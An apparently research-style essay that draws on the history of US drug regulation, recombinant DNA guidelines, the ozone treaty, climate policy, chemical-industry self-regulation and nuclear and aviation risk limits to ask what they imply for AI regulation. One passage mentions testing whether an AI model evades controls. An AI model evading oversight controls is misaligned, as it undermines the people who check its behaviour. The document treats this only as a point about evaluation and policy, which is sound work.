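The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned companies from shipping adulterated or misbranded food and drugs between states. *Diagnosing Policy Dynamics* (Stores, 2009) explains that the Act regulated what companies put on labels. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it covered false claims about a drug's ingredients but not about what the drug could cure. The next year Congress banned false claims about cures, but only if the seller intended to defraud buyers.

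Intent was hard to prove. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* describes Banbar, a weed extract that could kill diabetics if they took it instead of insulin. A court acquitted its producer. In another case, the government spent ten years and $75,000 removing tuberculosis claims from a medicine that had begun as a horse liniment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not stop the sale of a poisonous drug if its label was accurate.

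After contaminated medicines killed 21 children in St Louis and Camden, Congress passed the Biologics Act of 1902, which required makers of vaccines and similar products to hold federal licences. Congress did not extend this stricter system to ordinary drugs.

### Five years of stalled bills

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an official in the Department of Agriculture, organised a group to draft a replacement for the 1906 Act. Cavers was one of the drafters, but most of the ideas came from FDA officials who had struggled to enforce the old law. Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor, introduced their bill that June. It would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, made false claims easier to punish and given the FDA control over advertising.

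At the first hearings, industry witnesses often admitted that the old law needed amending, then attacked the new bill. Cavers thought companies were afraid to defeat the bill outright, because consumers might conclude that the industry could not survive regulation. They aimed instead for a law narrow enough to leave their business largely unchanged, and their lawyers drafted rival bills.

Each interest fought a different provision. Makers of branded remedies wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a misbranded product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to strictly limit such seizures. Apple growers, worried about limits on pesticide residues, wanted courts to have more power to overturn the department's rules. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied successfully to keep its control over advertising, even though more and more leading food and drug advertisers preferred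 the FDA because they thought it could better control the industry's "black sheep". The advertisers' reason fits the common-rule route to regulation.

The medical profession gave little help. The American Medical Association (AMA) complained about the government's proposed powers in 1933 and gave only lukewarm support the next year. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) says that people widely recognised the 1906 Act as obsolete by the 1930s but disagreed bitterly about its replacement.

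### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In September 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new treatment for bacterial infections. The company's chief pharmacist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic ingredient of antifreeze. The company checked the product's appearance, flavour and fragrance but not its safety, although published research had already shown that diethylene glycol was dangerous.

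The medicine killed about 105 people. Gaw (2015) reports in *Drugs that will take little lives* that the FDA recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons shipped. The FDA could act only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. Massengill paid $26,100 in fines for misbranding, but would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution".

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a common explanation for laws like the one that followed. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event angers the public, and politicians respond by regulating. A competing theory is that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

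The history of the 1938 Act only partly supports the tragedy narrative. Newspapers covered the deaths, but Cavers complains that they mostly ignored the bill. The *New York Times* put it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Months after the Act passed, Cavers suspected that few Americans knew about it. Officials did much to turn the deaths into a case for reform. A later book by Carpenter, reviewed in Melnick's *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (2011), shows how the FDA used the disaster to revive the stalled bill. The agency drew attention to the death of a young white girl from Oklahoma, although far more of the victims were African-American men who had taken the drug for venereal disease.

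It is hard to know how long the bill would have taken without the deaths. Cavers thought that some law was almost certain to pass, while FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) doubts that it could have passed without public support. The disaster's effect on the law's content is clearer. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. The earlier bills had no such requirement, and Cavers thought the poisoning could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. The drafters' task in 1933 was only to revise the law within its existing framework, and Cavers judged in hindsight that Congress would not have accepted a broad licensing system.

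Kingdon's theory of policy windows therefore explains most of the Act, which reformers had ready before the disaster, but not its most important provision for new drugs. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the government its safety studies, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Officials could block the drug by objecting within 60 days, or within up to 180 days if they extended the review. If they did not object, the company could start selling without their formal approval.

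### Drug prices, thalidomide and the 1962 Act

The next reform began as an attack on high prices. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission published a study of how antibiotics were made and priced (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). The following year Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry. FDA historian John Swann says Kefauver thought patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising was misleading them. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. It also required proof that a drug worked.

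The industry fought hardest against the patent provisions, and a Senate committee removed them. The industry's trade association was more willing to accept some FDA review of effectiveness. The AMA opposed this, arguing that doctors could judge a drug only through long experience with it. Many clinical pharmacologists, who study how drugs act in patients, wanted controlled trials. In June 1962 administration officials and Senate staff met industry lawyers without Kefauver and agreed to weaken the bill further.

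Thalidomide then changed the politics. Companies in Europe and elsewhere had sold it as a sedative, and pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in around 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly asked the company that wanted to sell it in the United States for more evidence, which kept the 60-day limit from expiring. Hooper and Henderson (2024) point out in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that the FDA was still reviewing the application when the harm became known, contrary to the common belief that it had rejected the drug.

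The company had also given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors while it waited for approval, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. About 20,000 patients received the tablets, including at least 207 pregnant women. Seventeen of the women later reported having babies with deformities, although Hooper and Henderson count 12 American victims.

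Kefauver told the press about the drug in July 1962 to revive a bill that was losing momentum. Melnick reports that congressional staff supplied the *Washington Post* story that made Kelsey famous. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October. They changed the system in several ways:

| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | 1962 Amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must show before selling a new drug | Nothing | That it is safe | That it is safe and works for its stated use |
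| If the FDA does not decide | No decision needed | The company can usually sell after 60 days | The company must wait |
| Tests on people | No federal rules | Qualified experts could test unapproved drugs | The company must notify the FDA first, and doctors must obtain consent, with exceptions |

The rules on human tests were a direct response to thalidomide, since many of the patients had not known that they were taking an experimental drug. The requirement to prove effectiveness was less closely connected to thalidomide. As Hooper and Henderson point out, thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the FDA already had the power to reject unsafe drugs. Melnick describes the new requirement as mostly confirming what the agency already did. FDA reviewers had argued that they could not judge whether a drug's risk was acceptable without knowing whether the drug helped.

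The industry partly shaped that requirement. A company needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, rather than a preponderance of all the evidence, so it could win approval even if other good studies disagreed. Kefauver's original attempt to lower prices mostly failed. Thalidomide helped pass the parts of the bill that the public could connect with safety, whether or not those parts would have prevented the drug's harm.

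### How a drug wins approval

The company must prove its case, so missing evidence counts against it. It starts with laboratory and animal studies, then asks to test the drug on people. In phase 1, it usually gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether the treatment seems to work. In phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in 300 to 3,000 patients.

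In the strongest trials, researchers assign patients to groups at random, and neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. If one group then does much better, the drug is the most likely explanation. Congress had not spelled out these methods, so FDA scientists decided that a "well-controlled" study normally meant a randomised, double-blind trial. Melnick describes how universities and drug companies adopted the same standard. Haas's theory of expert influence fits this stage better than it fits the passage of either law, because once Congress had given the agency power over new drugs, a small group of specialists could decide what counted as proof.

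Large trials can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a drug taken by 10 million people would harm about 10,000 of them. Companies must therefore report side effects after approval, and the FDA can change the label or withdraw the drug.

Melnick considers this later monitoring the weak part of the system. The FDA pharmacologists who reviewed trial results before approval had more prestige in the agency than the epidemiologists who studied drugs afterwards, and were reluctant to admit mistakes. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Three years later Congress gave the FDA more power to order safety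 studies and label changes after approval.

### How many older drugs lacked evidence

The 1962 Amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. From 1966, expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences examined the evidence for these drugs. The FDA then decided which could stay on the market, a stage that became known as the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI). Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes the review of these drugs as a sign of the agency's new emphasis on effectiveness.

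By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 (about 31%) ineffective, and was still deciding on the other 167. The 31% had failed even though their makers could have run good trials at any time. Some of these drugs may have worked without anyone proving it, so the figure better measures how many lacked evidence than how many were useless. But FDA reviewers had kept out some ineffective drugs before 1962, so it could understate the share of ineffective drugs that companies would have sold without any review.

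Removing a product was also slower than keeping it off the market. Manufacturers challenged the FDA in court, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld its power to require evidence from controlled studies. More than 20 years after the law changed, the agency still had not finished the review.

### The cost of waiting

*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) accepts that companies should test drugs before selling them, but argues that compulsory testing causes deaths in two ways. Patients die while they wait for a good drug, and companies abandon other drugs because testing costs too much.

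In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what patients had lost because of the 1962 Amendments. He used data from before the Amendments to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. The model predicted that companies would keep introducing about 40 new drugs a year, but the actual number fell to about 16. Peltzman blamed the law for the difference and found little sign that it had reduced the share of ineffective drugs. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

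This method attributes to the law anything else that changed after 1962. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before then, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The larger American fall suggests that regulation substantially reduced the number of new drugs per dollar, although much of the decline had other causes. Counting drugs also gives the loss of a cure for a fatal disease the same weight as the loss of a minor variation on a sedative.

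Estimates of the lives lost to drug delays can be uncertain. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell, a leading critic of these delays, estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its manufacturer soon withdrew the tablets because they had seriously damaged some patients' eyes and other organs. Practolol might still have saved more people than it harmed, but American patients avoided that damage because the FDA had not approved it.

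Another reply is that patients cannot easily judge medicines for themselves. According to a 1977 article on the Cato Institute's website, manufacturers made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where they faced weaker rules. But this is a stronger argument for making companies provide evidence than for any particular length of review.

Officials have their own reason for caution, because the public can identify the victims of a bad drug that the FDA approved but rarely the people who died waiting for a good one. The AIDS epidemic made those people visible, and the agency let some patients have promising drugs earlier. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet review deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) discusses Carpenter's criticism of this bargain. He and his colleagues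 found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA analysts disputed the result.

### Common tests for several countries

By the 1980s a drug company often had to repeat similar studies to satisfy regulators in different countries. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan created what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Three of the six founding members were regulators, and the other three were trade associations representing drug companies. The members agreed on technical guidelines for testing drugs and on a common format for applications.

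The guidelines bind companies only where national authorities adopt them, and each authority still decides whether to approve a drug. Since a 2015 reform, only regulators have given final approval to a guideline. Industry scientists know a great deal about testing, and removing duplicate studies can speed up approval and spare animals. But companies save money if the common standard is lower. One guideline shortened the longest general toxicity studies in rats from 12 months to six. Its supporters said longer studies rarely revealed anything important, while critics thought companies had gained at patients' expense.

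Under another ICH guideline, about 1,500 people should generally have taken a drug before it is approved for long-term use in a condition that is not life-threatening. Regulators can set such a number because each patient provides separate evidence about harm, and researchers can stop the trial if too many become ill. A global AI catastrophe, however, could harm everyone at once, leaving no comparison group, and the first case would already be the disaster that testing was meant to prevent. Developers can test whether a model gives dangerous advice or evades controls, but those tests don't measure how likely its release is to lead to catastrophe. A regulator would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with the same 95% confidence, that the annual risk was below 1 in 1,000.

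## When did agreement fail to bring law, and when did it work without a disaster?

People looking for AI precedents turn to nuclear power, aviation and medicines because governments ended up regulating all three, which makes them a biased sample. If experts agreed about the dangers of 50 technologies and legislatures passed binding laws for three of them, anyone who studied only those three would find that law followed agreement every time, although the true rate was 6%.

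The bias also makes causes hard to identify. A condition that all three industries shared may look essential, even if it was just as common among dangerous technologies that went unregulated. Four cases with different outcomes provide some contrast: genetic engineering in the 1970s, the ozone layer, climate change, and the chemical industry after the Bhopal disaster.

### Genetic engineering: rules attached to grants

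Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist phoned Berg to object because the bacteria used in such work can live in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how molecular biologists voluntarily stopped such experiments in 1974. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on how to resume. The experiments had caused no known disaster.

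Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research. In June 1976 the NIH issued safety rules based on the Asilomar principles. Fredrickson stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that these were guidelines, not regulations. Scientists had to follow them to get NIH money, and other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. Companies that paid for their own experiments did not have to follow them.

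Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate DNA research in 1977 and 1978. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. But supporters of a law disagreed about whether it should stop states and cities from setting stricter rules. Many scientists opposed the bills, especially after they learned of the heavy penalties, and Congress gradually lost interest. The experts had agreed that the risk justified caution, but they did not want a law to enforce it.

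Their view of the risk was also changing. Infectious disease specialists, whom the molecular biologists had largely failed to consult, thought the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and exempted many experiments. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the NIH kept relaxing the guidelines as experience accumulated and the feared dangers did not appear.

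The NIH guidelines still did not cover private companies. When the NIH revised them, the health secretary asked agencies such as the FDA to use their existing powers to extend them to industry. The NIH could protect the confidentiality of company data only to a limited extent, which gave companies a reason not to submit their plans for review. Local governments could also act. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977, although Time's *Doomsday* describes its standards as only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

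The lack of a statute may have done little harm, because the danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. Fredrickson hoped that Congress would not revive the bills, and valued guidelines partly because officials could revise them as knowledge improved. But the first full revision took two and a half years, so this advantage was smaller in practice. The guidelines had force because one agency paid for most of the research. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a condition on research grants would have little effect on them.

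### Ozone: the order of events

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. They also destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light and so protects people from skin cancer. DuPont was the world's largest producer, with about a quarter of global capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, and Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, provide most of this chronology:

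| Date | Science | US politics and public opinion | DuPont |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Two chemists propose that CFCs destroy ozone | Consumers turn against aerosols | Promises to stop production if credible research shows a significant threat |
| 1977–78 | Research continues | Congress authorises regulation, and the government bans most CFC aerosols | Loses much of its aerosol business |
| 1980–84 | Predicted ozone loss falls to 2–4% | Plans for wider limits stall | Opposes new limits and stops funding research on substitutes |
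| 1985–86 | British scientists find a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica | Campaigners and officials call for deep cuts | Supports international limits in September 1986 |
| 1987 | Researchers have yet to prove what caused the hole | The Senate votes 80–2 for strong action, and countries adopt the Montreal Protocol in September | Supports the treaty |
| 1988 | A scientific panel confirms the link to CFCs and finds losses over the northern hemisphere | The Senate approves the treaty unanimously | Announces a complete phase-out in March |

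DuPont changed its position before the treaty, but after consumers and Congress had damaged its business. In its September 1986 statement, the company still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, but thought it prudent to limit them because scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It estimated that substitutes could be available in about five years if companies had the right incentives. The Montreal Protocol called for halving CFCs over roughly a decade, which was more than DuPont thought the science required.

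Du Pont accepted a full phase-out of CFCs only after the 1987 treaty. In early March 1988 its chairman said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, and three weeks later the company reversed its position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Falkner (2005) calls the treaty a partial solution that later revisions transformed. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

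### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

Sunstein's explanation is that the treaty was an exceptionally good bargain for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, about 170 times as much. Even if no other country took part, the benefits to Americans would be about 65 times the cost. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a forecast of more than 5 million skin cancer deaths by 2165, but the conclusion would hold even if the costs were many times higher. According to Sunstein, a similar study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration.

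Grundmann (2012) rejects this account in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, arguing that a coalition of scientists and officials won despite long resistance from the White House, and that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. He also points out that Congress authorised limits on CFCs in 1977, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. The economic study may still have helped the coalition win the final argument in 1987, but it cannot explain the preceding ten years of pressure.

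Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had become barely profitable, and US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs. Few customers would pay that voluntarily, so the company needed governments to create a market for them by limiting CFCs everywhere.

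This helps explain why DuPont wanted a treaty, but it is a weaker explanation of the timing. CFC profits had been poor since the late 1970s, yet DuPont fought new limits until 1986. The discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of strict American regulation probably did more to change its position. The new market was also less profitable than DuPont had hoped, because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning and other processes that did not need its products.

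Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives the most credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who influenced both the US government and DuPont. The influence of DuPont's own scientists is good evidence for this. In 1986 they calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and managers accepted their advice to support a limit. One of the scientists later served on the panel whose findings led to the phase-out.

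These explanations are mostly compatible. Scientists identified the danger, public pressure made restrictions likely, and DuPont then had a commercial reason to prefer one rule for everyone. This case comes closest to the common-rule route, because American producers were losing business to companies under weaker rules. But DuPont did not start the process, and without the earlier domestic ban it would have had less reason to seek a treaty.

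No accident preceded the treaty, but the ozone hole had much of the effect that a disaster might have had. It was sudden, visible and alarming, so it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which includes events that reveal possible future harm. An alarming test result from an AI model could have a similar effect, but only if the public could understand it as easily as the ozone hole.

### Climate change: agreement without a cheap remedy

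Scientists have agreed for decades that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but binding limits on emissions are still weak or uneven. In 1992 more than 180 countries signed a framework convention on climate change, but it set no numerical limits, largely because the United States resisted them. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments.

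The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, required developed countries together to cut emissions to about 5% below their 1990 level by 2008–12. Some targets required very little. Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had already fallen by 30% as its economy collapsed. The United States never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each country to submit a target, but countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Some places do have enforceable limits. The European Union, for example, has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005.

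Several conditions that helped the ozone treaty were missing in the 1990s:

- **Affordable substitutes.** CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, while much of the economy ran on fossil fuels. One influential estimate put the cost of Kyoto to the United States at $325 billion, about 15 times the estimate for Montreal before adjusting for inflation.
- **Producers who could profit from the change.** A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could also make the replacements. Oil and coal companies had no comparable advantage in replacing their own products.
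- **A reason to act alone.** The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. Prominent analyses suggested that it would lose money under Kyoto even if every party complied.
- **Payments that could bring in poorer countries.** Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that CFC controls were valuable enough for rich countries to pay poorer ones to cooperate. The likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay wealthy emitters to stop.

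Unlike Kyoto, the Montreal Protocol also used trade sanctions to discourage countries from staying out or breaking the rules. Sunstein describes how politicians saw the costs and benefits at the time, without endorsing their estimates. Critics thought the main economic analyses understated the benefits of limiting climate change. An industry-funded study predicted that Kyoto would cost each American household $2,700 a year, a figure Sunstein considers wildly inflated.

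Companies had given similar warnings about CFCs. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. Switching to substitutes later proved manageable, partly because regulation gave companies a reason to develop them. Regulation can therefore lead to a cheap remedy as well as result from one. Smith (1998) compares DuPont's resistance in the early 1980s with that of several oil companies in the 1990s. DuPont's change of position shows that an industry's early opposition need not last, but the company had a new product to sell.

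### Responsible Care: an industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with a 1986 law that required companies to report their toxic releases to the public. Chemical companies worried about their collective reputation, because most people did not distinguish between good and bad producers. In 1989 their main US trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

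The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for reducing pollution. Each company set its own goals and assessed its own progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had not done so by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the results. A member of its board described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

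King and Lenox used the reports that the 1986 law required, covering 3,606 plants at about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. This let them measure how quickly members and non-members improved, even when their products differed.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants. Companies with higher emissions for their size and sector were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership could hide poor performers by making all companies look equally responsible.

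Emissions across the industry fell by almost half, and the rate of improvement rose after Responsible Care began. The faster improvement came from non-members, while members improved no faster than before. The code might have put pressure on non-members, but so might the new public data. The study explains only a small part of the variation between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

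Two later studies give a more mixed picture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership reduced accidents. The estimated reduction was 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants with one method and 0.66 with another, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The results for pollution and accidents may differ because an accident can ruin the company responsible, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution.

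King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's INPO, which had a government regulator behind it. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective industry programmes rely on outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and often on independent checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. An AI developer's safety framework shares a weakness of the original programme if the developer chooses its own goals and no outsider can penalise it for missing them.

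### Comparing the seven cases

In this table, a low-cost remedy is a precaution that would let an industry keep providing most of what its customers want at a modest extra cost. Where no law followed, the entries describe the period when politicians or companies were deciding what to do. Many entries are judgements that another historian might make differently.

| Case and outcome | Expert agreement before the law | Industry support before the law | Disaster shortly before | Low-cost remedy available | Regulator already in place |
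|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: licensing, 1954 | Partly, on radiation limits | Yes, the law opened the market | No | Unclear, no industry yet | Yes |
| Aviation: licensing, 1926 | Yes | Mostly | Partly, a Navy airship crash | Yes | No |
| Medicines: proof of safety, 1938 | Partly | Mostly opposed | Yes | Yes | Yes, with weak powers |
| Recombinant DNA: funding conditions only | Yes, on caution | No clear support; many scientists opposed | No | Yes | Partly, the main funder |
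| Ozone: binding treaty, 1987 | Yes, on the long-term danger | Partly, DuPont from 1986 | No, but an alarming discovery | Yes, within years | In the US, not worldwide |
| Climate change: weak or uneven limits | Yes | Mostly opposed in the US | No single disaster | No | In the US, not worldwide |
| Chemicals: voluntary code, 1989 | Unclear | For a code, not a law | Yes, five years earlier | Partly | Yes |

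Expert agreement does not always produce strong binding limits, even after decades, as climate change shows. Binding rules can come without a disaster, as they did for nuclear power and ozone, and they can come despite industry opposition, as the 1938 medicines law did.

The table also suggests a weaker pattern. In all four cases that produced strong binding rules, either an important part of the industry supported the rules or a disaster had just happened. In the other three, the industry did not clearly support a binding law. If this holds more widely, support from AI developers could matter more than further agreement among outside experts, at least until a disaster occurs.

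However, seven cases are too few to establish the pattern. Even if each of the five conditions were simply present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of those. Several other patterns would fit the cases just as well. Adding the four contrasting cases does not make the sample representative, because they are also famous and well documented. To estimate how often agreement leads to law, researchers would need to list dangers on which experts had agreed, without knowing the outcomes, and then follow each one, including those that never reached a legislature.

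## Can estimates of AI risk be turned into legal safety limits?

Neil Thompson has remarked that nuclear power and aviation would not tolerate the risks AI experts describe. This suggests holding AI developers to the same limits on risk as those industries. Engineers call such a limit a risk acceptance criterion, and an operator that exceeds it must make the activity safer or stop. Nuclear and aviation regulators use numerical limits like this, but mostly as guidance, and each one covers something much narrower than the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world.

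### What the existing numbers limit

| Regulator | Level of risk | What it applies to | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | About 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | Each separate system failure that would kill two or more people, usually destroying the aircraft | Guidance on how to meet a binding rule |
| US nuclear | 0.1% of the risk of sudden death from all other accidents | An average person living within 1 mile of a plant | Policy goal |
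| US nuclear | 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes | People living within 10 miles of a plant | Policy goal |
| US nuclear | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Severe damage to the core of one reactor | Benchmark for the regulator's staff |
| UK nuclear | 1 in 10,000 a year (upper level) and 1 in 1 million a year (broadly acceptable) | One member of the public killed by an accident at a site | Targets |

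The one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document without the force of law. A calculated value up to three times higher can still pass. The binding American rule is the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which updated criteria from 1970. It omits the figure and requires only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault.

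British regulators developed this figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They started with the rate of severe accidents at the time, about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that a new design should have less than one severe accident caused by system faults per 10 million flight-hours. Adding up the risks of every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the risk, one per billion flight-hours. *AMJ25.1309*, a European guidance text, calls the assumption of 100 arbitrary. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, 56 years after Congress first required aircraft to have federal certificates.

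The limit of one per billion flight hours applies to each kind of failure separately, so it allows more accidents than it first seems to. Suppose a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours. One kind of failure exactly at the limit would cause 0.1 accidents on average, but 100 different kinds would together cause about ten. The FAA says these values are not its goals for the accident rate. A manufacturer can meet the limit and still not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

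### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but left the Atomic Energy Commission to decide what that meant. The commission's engineers could not yet calculate the probability of an accident, so they assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and required designs that could withstand them. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method for calculating the overall risk of an ordinary reactor existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

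The study's engineers broke each accident into steps. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed safety system and works backwards to the broken parts or human errors that could have caused it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the two happen together about once in 100,000 years, assuming the failures are independent. If an earthquake could cause both, they might happen together much more often.

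The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

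The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers while regulators were still concentrating on large pipe breaks. Its account of how accidents could happen was therefore more useful than its estimate of the total risk, and the same may be true of early attempts to model AI risk.

Risk estimates could also change a great deal when they were recalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) describes two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. One was estimated to be about 13 times more likely than the other to have an accident, until recalculation cut the difference to a factor of two.

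### How the nuclear goals became guidance

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's outside safety committee urged it to set numerical goals, and in 1980 the committee suggested a limit on serious core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In 1981 the industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed the same limit, which it expected to mean one accident as serious as Three Mile Island every few decades across all American reactors.

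The NRC proposed that core-damage figure in 1982, adopted it for a trial period in 1983 and left it out of the final policy in 1986. It kept the two 0.1% goals, reasoning that people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern if the added risk was that small. In 1990 it brought back the core-damage figure as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark", but said the calculations were still too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) confirms that the 1986 policy was not a regulation. The policy mainly influenced how the NRC decided whether to order improvements at existing plants.

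Two problems that the NRC could not solve also affect AI. In 1983 it excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Deliberate misuse is among the main dangers of frontier AI, so an AI limit that excluded it would miss much of what worries experts. The NRC also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but it spent years trying to define a large release and gave up in 1993.

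Britain had licensed nuclear sites for almost 30 years before the Health and Safety Executive published guidance on tolerable risk (HSE 1988). An inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor had recommended such guidance in 1986. If a risk falls between the upper level and the lower, "broadly acceptable" level, an operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper level was once the limit of what regulators would tolerate, but Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* explains that a later revision made it a target, which an operator may exceed with an extremely strong justification.

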